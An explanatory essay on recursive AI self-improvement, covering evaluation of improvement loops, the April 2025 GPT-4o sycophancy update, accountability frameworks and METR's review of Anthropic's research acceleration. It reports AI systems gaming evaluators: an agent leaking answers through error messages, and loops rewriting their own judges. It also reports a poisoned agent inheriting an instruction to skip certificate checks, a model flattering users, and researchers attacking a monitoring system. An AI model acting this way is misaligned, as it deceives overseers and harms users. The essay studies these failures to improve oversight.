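*Θ* is the model and *H* is its harness, the instructions and other material around the model that it uses to carry out tasks. *Φ* is the improvement procedure, which adapts the system, trains it and verifies proposed changes. *D* is the stored experience. A change is inherited if *Φ* keeps it and later rounds build on it.

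A separate evaluator, *E*, judges the system. It consists of tasks and a rule for scoring them, *Q*, and *Φ* cannot read, train on or modify any of it. The system has improved over *K* rounds only if its score on *E* is higher at the end:

*J*_Q(*Θ*_K, *H*_K) > *J*_Q(*Θ*₀, *H*₀)

So *Φ* can contain as many checks as its designers like, and passing them still doesn't count as proof of improvement.

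Yang and Xu applied this to a simulated robot arm controlled by a language model. The model stayed fixed, and an AI proposer rewrote the rules and facts in its instructions. A first check rejected forbidden edits, such as a rule to skip a safety check. The procedure then ran the old and new instructions on validation tasks and kept the new ones only if they passed at least three more attempts and were no less safe. Yang and Xu then tested the kept versions on types of task that the procedure had not used. Versions from five runs passed 18 to 42 more of the 99 attempts than the original instructions did.

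In the hidden tasks, the robot also touched the table seven times, always under improved instructions. Its tools report the position of the gripper's tip, but the part that touched the table each time sits 12 millimetres lower. The agent could not observe this hazard, so Yang and Xu concluded that the software controlling the arm's motion should keep the gripper clear of the table.

A bad change can outlast the conditions that produced it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted tasks that rewarded an agent for ignoring a website's security certificate. The agent added a lasting instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

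Hidden tasks are not enough if the hidden test's grader makes the same mistakes as the grader inside the loop. Chen, Zhu and Zheng express the problem this way:

expected measured gain = true gain + *λ* × (increase in the loop judge's bias)

*λ* (lambda) is the extent to which the outside grader shares that bias. Suppose the judge inside the loop gives longer answers higher scores than they deserve, and the system learns to gain 5 points by writing more. The answers are no better, but the score from an outside grader with *λ* = 1 also rises by 5 points, and the score from one with *λ* = 0.4 rises by 2.

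### From formal proof to self-assessment

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Chen and colleagues, ranks kinds of feedback by how easily a loop can go wrong under each.

| Evaluator | Strength or weakness |
|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | Accepts only valid proofs, so a loop can run indefinitely without keeping a false one |
| Running code against tests | Reliable for what the tests cover, but a program can pass and still be wrong |
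| AI judge or reward model | Limited by the judge's own competence, and a loop can learn to please it |
| The model's own confidence | Cheapest to obtain and easiest to game |

Loops with stronger evaluators have generally achieved more, though the survey presents this as an observation about the literature, not a measured law. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems that discovered new algorithms or mathematical constructions, relied on the two strongest kinds of evaluator. In another study, models from three providers criticised their own answers for ten rounds without outside information. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 percent, and the models mostly reworded what they had. A single verification step in the third round led them to make substantive changes again.

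The stronger evaluators cover fewer tasks. A proof checker can't test whether a chatbot's advice is kind, so developers who insist on the strongest evaluators will tend to improve whatever is easiest to check.

The ranking depends on a goal that has already been chosen. Chen and colleagues divide the choice of a research direction into two parts. The first is coming up with the right questions and noticing when an old one has stopped mattering. The second is judging a proposed direction, which resembles other kinds of evaluation, and researchers can test how well models do it. When twelve leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, they were consistently too optimistic about whether the work was sound.

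### An audit of self-improvement claims

Chen, Zhu and Zheng also checked how often researchers run the tests their claims require. They searched for papers posted up to October 17, 2026 that mentioned recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that gets better at improving itself. Of the 173 records, 114 described a working loop with an experiment, and 90 of those called their own system recursively self-improving.

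| What the 90 studies reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Some test beyond the tasks used in development, including partial or unclear separation | 90% |
| A test on tasks that had played no part in choosing changes | 60% |
| A comparison with another method given the same budget | 37% |
| At least two repeats of the whole loop, with the results tested | 22% |
| A control such as shuffled feedback or random acceptance | 19% |

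The true figures may be lower. An AI assistant did most of the initial coding, and when people checked a random sample, only 45 percent of the self-described recursive studies in it used fully separate tasks and 14 percent tested repeated runs.

The evidence was thinnest for the most ambitious claim, that a system had become better at making improvements. A better final product doesn't establish this, because an unchanged procedure may have reached a version that was easier to improve. The direct test is to give the old and new procedures identical copies of one system and the same budget. In one study that did so, the new procedure added 7.2 points and the old one 4.9. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better procedure, only four made this comparison.

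A missing test does not mean a claim is false. The audit also covers only published work, and frontier developers run many of their loops in private.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People with plenty of time to think can also keep the wrong change. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28 and acknowledged that such behaviour could affect users' mental health.

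Some testers had warned OpenAI that the model seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account from DeepLearning.AI. But OpenAI's standard evaluations had not found a problem, and users in A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups of people, had rated the new one favourably. OpenAI launched it because of those ratings.

The testers had no way to record their unease as a test result. Their instructions covered tone and style but did not mention sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had discussed the risk for a while but had no deployment evaluation that tracked it. OpenAI therefore weighed several favourable measurements against a vague impression when it made the decision.

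The favourable measurements were also less independent than they looked. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and that this update had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their ratings will produce more of it, and an A/B test based on users' reactions will then favour the more flattering model. In terms of the equation above, the final test shared the bias of the training signal.

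A tester's unease was a reason for OpenAI to look for the cause before release, particularly when no existing test covered the behaviour. This is true even though users' ratings are evidence of what they like, and OpenAI could not reasonably let every vague doubt stop a launch.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Coinlive reports that the company planned to add sycophancy evaluations to its safety review and block any model that failed them. It had not announced the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it promised to tell users about such changes in future. These rules address the flaw OpenAI had missed, but there will again be no test for the next unexpected flaw. Much therefore still depends on how much weight the company gives to testers who think something is wrong but can't yet say what.

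### When AI systems judge the changes

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI reported that leading models preferred their own output to better human work. If one of these models both proposed and judged changes, it could reject a person's better alternative and record the decision as an improvement.

AI judges are already common in self-improvement research. In the audit by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 34 of the 90 studies guided their loops at least partly with the system's own judgment or another learned judge. In 14 studies, the system could change its own evaluator, rubric or tests. Of those, 8 reported no fixed outside reference to control the changes, so a rising score may only mean that the evaluation became easier.

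Using a judge from another company does not guarantee independence. In one experiment, a model trained against its own judge. The judge accepted more and more of the model's answers, while their accuracy stayed the same. Judges from other model families also accepted the false answers.

In their own audit, an AI assistant and a person separately coded a sample of 30 studies and disagreed on 177 points. A third reader, who didn't know which answers were the AI's, sided with the person on 174 of them. The AI's answers matched the final ones on 81 percent of all points. That may be good enough for a first pass, but it is risky for a loop in which each decision builds on the last.

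Developers still have good reasons to use AI judges, which are fast and cheap. In an early test of the method, cited by Chen and colleagues, AI judges agreed with people about 80 percent of the time. Human ratings can also mislead, as the GPT-4o case shows. A developer can limit the danger by regularly checking the judge against a fixed set of answers that people have marked. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, one of the systems in the audit, does this before it replaces an old grader with a new one.

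When an AI system decides which changes to keep, whoever chooses the judge, writes its instructions and sets the score for acceptance has the power to steer that decision. If the system can rewrite the judge, even those people may lose track of the standard in use.

### Separating proposal from approval

Several researchers want to stop any one system from controlling every step from proposing a change to adopting it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes generating candidate changes, selecting one, and committing it to the next version. It proposes independently verifying and authorising updates, and keeping records so that they can be traced and undone. Pu and colleagues add that reviewers can't judge a change or reverse it properly unless they know what changed and why the system accepted it.

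Bhavsar suggests enforcing the separation with access controls. An agent could freely edit prompts and stored notes, would need permission to change source code or model weights, and could never edit its own judge. An instruction alone may not be enough. In the Meta-Agent Challenge benchmark, an agent that couldn't solve a task built a program designed to fail with error messages that contained the answers. It did this without editing the judge, so a safe evaluator also has to control what information it reveals.

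Separation slows development, and the usual objection is that human approval becomes a formality when there are too many changes to read. Karpathy, quoted by Kahn, expects frontier labs to use swarms of agents that test ideas on small models and move the best ones to larger models, while humans "(optionally)" contribute "on the edges". AI already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges.

The arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose 1,000 agents each run 12 experiments an hour, day and night, and keep 3 percent of their changes. They would keep 8,640 changes a day. At 15 minutes per review, checking them all would take 2,160 hours, or 270 people working eight-hour days. A company with 20 reviewers could give each change only about one minute.

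Reviewers could instead examine a random 5 percent, which would take 13 or 14 people. If one change in a hundred had the same flaw, the sample would contain about four examples, enough to reveal a pattern. A single dangerous change would still have a 95 percent chance of escaping review.

Human attention is limited, so it is better to review some changes more closely than others. Software can approve a small speed improvement that passes a hidden test and is easy to undo. People can concentrate on changes to the scoring rule, the agents' permissions and the safety checks, which are much rarer and affect every later decision. This depends on sorting the changes correctly, and an instruction to skip certificate checks could look like a routine fix.

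Human review can also fail when there is little to read. OpenAI had a single GPT-4o update to review, and some of its testers thought something seemed off. The company still launched it because user ratings were favourable.

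## Accountability: who must answer to whom

OpenAI published two explanations of its decision to launch the GPT-4o update. Whether it was accountable for that decision depends on whether anyone could have demanded an explanation, questioned it, and penalized the company for a bad one.

### An actor, a forum and possible consequences

People often call an organisation accountable as a compliment, meaning that it behaves openly and fairly. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens separates this sense from a second, in which accountability is an arrangement that lets somebody hold a decision-maker to account. People can agree on whether such an arrangement exists even if they disagree about what good behaviour is.

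*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body the actor answers to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

Bovens includes consequences in the definition of accountability because an actor that risks nothing is only offering information, though some scholars would leave them out. Consequences can include fines, a blocked decision, a forced resignation or bad publicity, and a body other than the one hearing the account can impose them. An ombudsman, for example, usually can't punish a government agency but can report it to a parliament that can.

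The developer kept change A, which added four points on a coding test but lost two on factual accuracy. It is accountable for that choice if a body can ask why coding mattered more, reject the answer, and then impose a consequence the developer would rather avoid, such as delaying the release.

Several neighbouring ideas can be present without accountability:

- Transparency means that outsiders can see what happened. A developer could publish every test result it has, and still nobody might have the authority to ask why it stopped using one of the tests.
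- Responsibility is a duty to do something well. An engineer who writes the scoring function for a keep-or-revert loop is responsible for what it rewards, even if nobody ever reviews the function.
- Liability is a legal duty to compensate people for harm. A company can pay an injured customer under a confidential settlement and never explain what went wrong.
- Trust is an attitude. People who relied on FrontierMath as an independent test trusted its makers, but that gave them no right to ask who had paid for it.

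Liability is the closest of these to accountability, because a court can question a company and impose a penalty. But it usually applies only after someone has suffered harm. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as holding that AI companies need regulation as well as liability, and agrees because liability doesn't give companies the right incentives. One reason is that a company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages can't fully deter it from risking a much larger harm.

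### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced two limits on Anthropic's own work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build more capable successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls the company's actions voluntary first steps that it hopes to formalise over time.

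The same essay proposes a law with a longer wait. Comparing the two shows what the voluntary version lacks.

| | Anthropic's own wait | The wait Amodei proposes for law |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first |
| Source of the duty | The company's promise, made "as an experiment" | Legislation |
| Who can change the length | Anthropic | A qualified agency could increase it |
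| Consequences of breaking it | Criticism, lost trust, perhaps resignations | Whatever penalties the law sets |

A promise can create accountability even if nobody forced the actor to make it. Bovens accepts that a duty can be informal or self-imposed, as when an organisation volunteers for an audit. He calls such arrangements horizontal accountability because the forum has no formal power over the actor. Whether a promise by Anthropic creates accountability therefore depends on what would happen if Anthropic broke it.

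If Anthropic quietly dropped the wait in March, employees could protest or resign, and METR, which now has evaluators working inside the company, could object. Customers could leave and journalists could write about it. But no outsider would have a clear right to make Anthropic resume the wait.

Outsiders would also need a way to tell whether a company had done what it announced. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* on a discussion site, one reader asked how anyone could tell a meaningful pause from a natural gap between training runs. Another thought an employee would expose a fake pause. That may be true, but relying on whistleblowers puts the burden on individuals who may lose their jobs, and it doesn't oblige the company to explain itself.

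Anthropic could also weaken the wait without abandoning it. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the promise, which covers models that advance the frontier and research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. With no outside forum, Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier, when their training has ended, and whether a project that makes training both safer and faster counts as capabilities research. In January it will also judge whether its safety and security have improved enough to end the training delay.

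The 14-day wait matters more than the six-week training delay, according to modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that most of the benefit comes from repeating the wait for each new model, which is also what outsiders would find hardest to monitor.

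The announcement was still better than none. Before it, the company would have broken no promise by using a new model for capabilities research on its third day. Critics now have a definite standard to cite, and legislators can learn from a trial whether such a rule is workable. Häggström considers the promise far too little, and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. On that view, 14 days would be too short even if a forum could enforce it.

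Anthropic's position can also change quickly. In October, Mowshowitz took the company's share prospectus to mean that it would accept embedded evaluators but would not otherwise slow down on its own (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). A month later, Anthropic announced two small unilateral steps. This change was toward caution, but nothing in the arrangement would prevent a change in the other direction.

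### Can a company answer to part of itself?

In most organisations employees answer to managers, who answer to executives, so a researcher at Anthropic who tampered with a test could be accountable to someone inside the company. It is harder to see how the company as a whole could be accountable to one of its own parts.

A useful test of accountability is whether the people being judged can cancel the consequences. If a chief executive can replace the members of a safety committee for blocking a release, the committee is only giving advice. If replacing them requires the consent of someone the executive doesn't control, the committee may be a real forum even though it is part of the company.

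Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust consists of people with no financial stake in the company, and it could have requested an outside review of the August risk report. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special share until enough of them have left, when the Trust would take control. Until then, the Trust can question the founders' decisions, but the founders and employees together may be able to overrule it.

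Ordinary investors are not an obvious substitute. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic created five classes of common stock and offered only one for sale.

OpenAI's safety committee has stronger outside support. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general set conditions under which the committee could require safety measures, including halting a model's release. The committee still belongs to the organisation it judges, but a public official has an interest in whether it keeps its powers. Bovens uses the term diagonal accountability for forums with little power of their own that report to a more powerful body. An internal committee can work this way if it can report to such a body without the executives' permission.

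Even a strong release committee reviews only some of the decisions that define progress. By the time it sees a finished model, the developer has already chosen the metrics and kept or discarded thousands of changes.

### Why this power should be accountable

The case for accountability has three premises:

1. Choices about what counts as progress affect people who had no part in them.
2. The people who make these choices gain or lose by the result.
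3. Mistakes are hard to reverse.

If all three are true, the people making the choices should have to answer to a forum they don't control. The conclusion depends on all three premises. A shopkeeper has a financial interest in prices, for example, but doesn't need to answer to such a forum because customers can see the prices and go elsewhere.

Judgments about what counts as progress in AI affect people who don't use it. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the definition of AGI influences company valuations, the timing of regulation and public research priorities. If Anthropic misjudges whether AI is accelerating its research, the mistake endangers people who have never used its products.

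Developers lose customers over faults that customers notice and dislike, so market pressure works poorly against faults that customers enjoy, and worse still against harm to people who aren't customers. This weakens the usual objection that users and markets already discipline developers, because a company that measures the wrong thing will build a worse product and lose customers. The GPT-4o case partly supports the objection, since OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. However, OpenAI had launched the update because users rated it favourably.

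A developer can reply to the second premise that its interests favour caution too, since a disaster would ruin its reputation. Investors, at least, did not punish Anthropic for its delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, rising about 8 percent in early trading that day, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before.

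A single day's share price is weak evidence, because shares move for many reasons, and it shows only that investors may reward a company for announcing restraint. Investors can't easily observe whether the company keeps a new model out of its research for 14 days, so the market gives it less reason to carry out the promise than to make it. Amodei (2026) himself warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own.

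The third premise is the easiest to overstate, because it is true of some decisions and false of others. Developers can withdraw a model, replace a benchmark or revert a change, often within days. But they can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. And if a flawed model helped build its successor, withdrawing it doesn't remove any flaws the successor inherited. Research priorities are also slow to reverse, because people have spent years building skills and tools around them. These differences are a reason to demand the most explanation for the decisions that are hardest to reverse.

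One objection to this conclusion is that overly rigorous control can, as Bovens warns, turn public agencies into rule-obsessed bureaucracies. If a developer had to give an outside forum a reason for each of 8,640 daily changes, it would soon give the same reason for all of them. The forum could learn more by examining the scoring rule that selected the changes.

### Who should have the last word?

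Bovens gives three purposes for accountability: to let citizens control those who act for them, to prevent abuse of power, and to help organisations learn from mistakes. An arrangement can serve one purpose well and another badly. METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey, for instance, gave the company detailed advice on asking better questions. It did much less to limit the company's power, since Anthropic kept the final decision, and it gave citizens no control.

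#### Developers

Developers know the most and can act the fastest. They see unreleased models, training logs and failed experiments, and they can replace a broken test the same day. Amodei also argues that a leading company can improve its rivals' behaviour. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Good practices can spread this way without a law.

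The weakness is that the developer judges its own conduct. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Anthropic's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them when they get in its way. Recruitment has a related limit. It rewards practices that candidates have heard of and like, so it puts little pressure on a company to reveal that its tests have stopped working. Few of the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed wanted companies to set thresholds alone.

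#### Researchers

Open criticism lets anyone correct anyone else. Singh and colleagues discovered the private testing on Chatbot Arena by collecting data from the public site without the companies' permission. They published enough detail for others to dispute their estimates.

But researchers usually can't impose consequences. Developers kept advertising results on Humanity's Last Exam after FutureHouse reported errors in it. Some professions give their members' judgments more force. Doctors, for example, answer to disciplinary tribunals that enforce binding standards, and Bovens treats such bodies as a distinct kind of forum. AI research has no equivalent that could stop someone from practising. Many researchers work for frontier developers or hope to, so a tribunal of peers would need members without such ties.

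#### Independent evaluators

An independent evaluator can have the technical skill to test AI models without depending on their success. It can also compare several companies' claims.

Karpf doubts that this distance can last. Amodei likens embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors are there because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. Pay is another difficulty. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator doing similar work for $80,000 would have a strong reason to apply for a job at the company under review. If evaluators earned the same as the company's staff, the money might come from funders who had also invested in it. Karpf compares the likely result to the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

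Access has not silenced METR, which counts against the most pessimistic version of this argument. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, and in November it publicly disagreed with how the company had described its own speed-up. METR's weakness is that it could not require Anthropic to act on either review.

#### Governments

A government can compel a company to answer, and in a democracy the government must answer to voters. Anthropic, for example, could not sell shares to the public until its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) took effect, and the US securities regulator has legal power over that step. A later version of the filing stated that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Securities law protects investors rather than the public at large, but this case shows that a body with legal power can obtain statements about AI progress from a developer.

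The main weakness of government oversight is that it is slow. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could barely program four years earlier and now write most of the leading developers' software. Legislation can take that long to pass. Governments also have interests of their own, such as national prestige or military advantage, and may lack the staff to challenge a developer's evidence.

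Lifland expects disputes over whether to block a model to be unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but still prefers giving a government the power to block models over letting companies weigh the risks and benefits of their own products. This preference is easier to defend if courts and legislators can review the government's decisions.

#### The affected public

The argument for accountability to the public is that the public bears the consequences. Branford and Kraft develop this argument using the work of political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that a society can oppress people through its ordinary routines, without anyone intending to. They find four of Young's five "faces of oppression" in AI benchmarking.

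| Form of oppression | How it appears in benchmarking |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | Many researchers work to raise shared scores, and rich companies turn the gains into products and influence |
| Marginalisation | Groups without large computing budgets can't compete, and work on less widely used languages earns little recognition |
| Powerlessness | Data workers, users and many researchers take part in the system but can't change its terms |
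| Cultural imperialism | One group's standards come to look neutral and universal |

They argue in two steps that these harms are unjust. First, the harms come from normal practices that each person can defend, such as a doctoral student choosing a popular benchmark to get published. Second, the harms are avoidable rather than just bad luck, because people built the system and could build it differently. Companies with the most influence are the most able to change the system, so they carry more of the responsibility.

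Excluded groups could write their own benchmarks, but Branford and Kraft argue that publishing a test doesn't make others adopt it. Popular tests come mostly from elite Western institutions. Kraft co-wrote an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, which found that several contained too many questions about men and Western places. A company that trains for such tests has little reason to pay for data about the rest of the world.

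This evidence supports the charge of skewed content better than the charge of oppression. A specialist in a language with few speakers may get less attention simply because fewer people need the work. But people live with the effects of tests they cannot contest, and that is reason enough to give the public more authority, even if the skew isn't oppression.

The structural argument makes accountability harder, however, because if the harm comes from thousands of defensible choices, there may be no single actor to question. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and notes that forums often deal with it by holding the organisation responsible for the collective result. For example, a forum could ask a developer why none of its headline benchmarks covered a language that millions of its users speak, without first finding the employee who left it out.

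One experiment shows that ordinary people can help set the standard. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic trained one model on the resulting rules and another on rules written by its own staff. The two performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the model trained on the public's rules showed less bias in nine social categories on BBQ. The participants wrote rules for training rather than a benchmark, but developers who reward a model for following a rule are also treating that behaviour as an improvement.

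Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. The participants had no power over which principles it kept. Bovens classes this sort of exercise as participation, because people contribute before a decision and cannot demand a justification or impose consequences afterwards. A public panel would come closer to being a forum if it could call the developer back a year later, ask what had happened to its recommendations, and refer the matter to a regulator if the answer was unsatisfactory.

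## Independent audits: who may look, and who may publish

A body that wants to question a developer needs evidence, and the developer holds nearly all of it. An audit is one way to get it. An outside auditor examines the developer's claims or conduct against stated criteria, with enough access to catch a false claim, and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on.

People also use the word loosely for several other kinds of work:

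| Kind of work | What it tries to establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test of a model | What a system can do, or how it behaves | METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release |
| Review of a company's report | Whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
| Certification | Whether a product or organisation meets a published standard | A certificate for a factory's quality controls |
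| Audit | Whether a company's claims are true and its conduct matches its commitments or an outside standard | A yearly audit of a company's accounts |

A good result in one of these can hide a bad result in another. METR (2026), for example, accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 but found the evidence for it inadequate. Similarly, testing a model can't show whether the company kept a promise about how it would use the model.

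Another difference is that an auditor would normally go back and check whether problems had been fixed. METR's *Updates*, a list of the organisation's work, includes an exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

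In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are talking about auditing frontier developers before the science is ready. Accountants can check a company's books against accounting rules, but AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that somebody could confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. METR, where Cotra works, has in the past declined to call itself an auditor.

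This is a strong objection to auditing a claim like "our model is safe", but a weaker one to auditing claims about what a company did. To check Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, an auditor can compare the date training ended with the company's usage logs. An auditor could also have counted Meta's private variants on Chatbot Arena from the site's records, without waiting for outside researchers to infer the number from public data. Much of the power to define progress consists of decisions like these, which leave records.

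### The parts of independence

An evaluator's independence has several parts, and an outsider can check each of them, though companies and journalists tend to describe an evaluator as simply independent or not. The last column shows the status of each part during METR's study of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

| Part | What a developer could do with this power | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
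| Selecting the auditor | Choose a friendly one | Anthropic invited METR |
| Paying the auditor | Reward a good verdict | Anthropic paid nothing but supplied free tokens |
| Deciding what the auditor sees | Withhold the worst evidence | METR saw a great deal, but Anthropic could refuse requests |
| Controlling the conclusions | Soften them | METR had sole control |
| Redacting the report | Hide the reasons for a conclusion | Anthropic could remove any non-public information |
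| Ending the arrangement | Threaten to do so after criticism | Anthropic could withdraw its cooperation |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial part of this standard. Chan and Huamani report that it is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its work, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Free tokens for using a company's models are a benefit, but METR could probably afford to buy its own.

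The operational half is harder to meet, because METR can't study a company's internal research unless the company gives it access. According to Bot Mutiny, METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even an evaluator that takes no money can therefore have a reason to hold back criticism.

Friendships and job prospects can also affect an auditor's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that if METR's staff had to meet the legal standard for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

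One member of the METR team that studied Anthropic had discussed a job there and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. METR's policy is to reduce such conflicts where it can and disclose any that remain. Disclosure lets readers decide how much to discount a finding, though few know enough to do this well.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

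From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff studied whether Anthropic's research was accelerating and how much of any acceleration came from AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training methods, computing power, headcount and AI use. They also saw forecasts for a future model.

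According to Brinsa, METR got more access than it expected. But METR worked from records and interviews. It neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

Public evidence about AI progress covers only released models, but a company's staff may have been using a stronger one for weeks. Anthropic told METR when models became available to most employees, so METR could place unreleased and released models on one timeline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at the public models could argue that ability jumped once and then progress returned to its old rate. Including the newer internal models makes that reading hard to defend. It also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

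METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's capability index. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

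Brinsa explains that the 95 percent interval covers only the error in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty about which models belong in the analysis and how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Changing only the assumed distribution of difficulty can move the estimate as low as 1.1 or as high as 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. A reader who saw only the interval would think that a speed-up of 1.2 was nearly ruled out.

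METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The first is that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. For example, if the index appeared to rise by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 in the later one, the speed-up would be 1.9, but if the true earlier rate was 13.6, it would be only 1.4. The second is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so the rivals' scores may be a poor guide to its progress. The two explanations imply different estimates of how much Anthropic has really sped up, and the benchmark scores don't show which is right.

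The index also measures only what benchmarks can grade. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, with clear instructions and checkable results. It called the link to broader real-world ability uncertain and noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated.

#### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but described this figure as substantially uncertain. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the question. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

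The 80 percent is a share of the increase in Anthropic's research speed, not of all its progress. If research moves at twice its old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. If the overall pace were 1.3 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to 1.24 times, and if it were 3 times, to 2.6. This arithmetic assumes that the effects of the different causes add up, which they may not. Hiring more researchers, for example, gives AI more people to assist.

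The interviews suggested how AI might be speeding up the work. One researcher told METR that some experiments had never seemed worth a day or two of coding, but that staff now tested many more of their ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

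METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Under Redwood Research's formula, a true twelvefold gain would make overall progress almost three times as fast, which is at the upper edge of what METR found plausible. Staff may have overestimated the effect or been thinking of tasks where AI helps most.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This may be the study's most consequential finding and is among the hardest to check, because Anthropic removed the details about bottlenecks.

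### What Anthropic redacted, and why

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions included estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods were improving, several important intermediate measures, and details of forecasts. METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and to say whether a finding depended on it.

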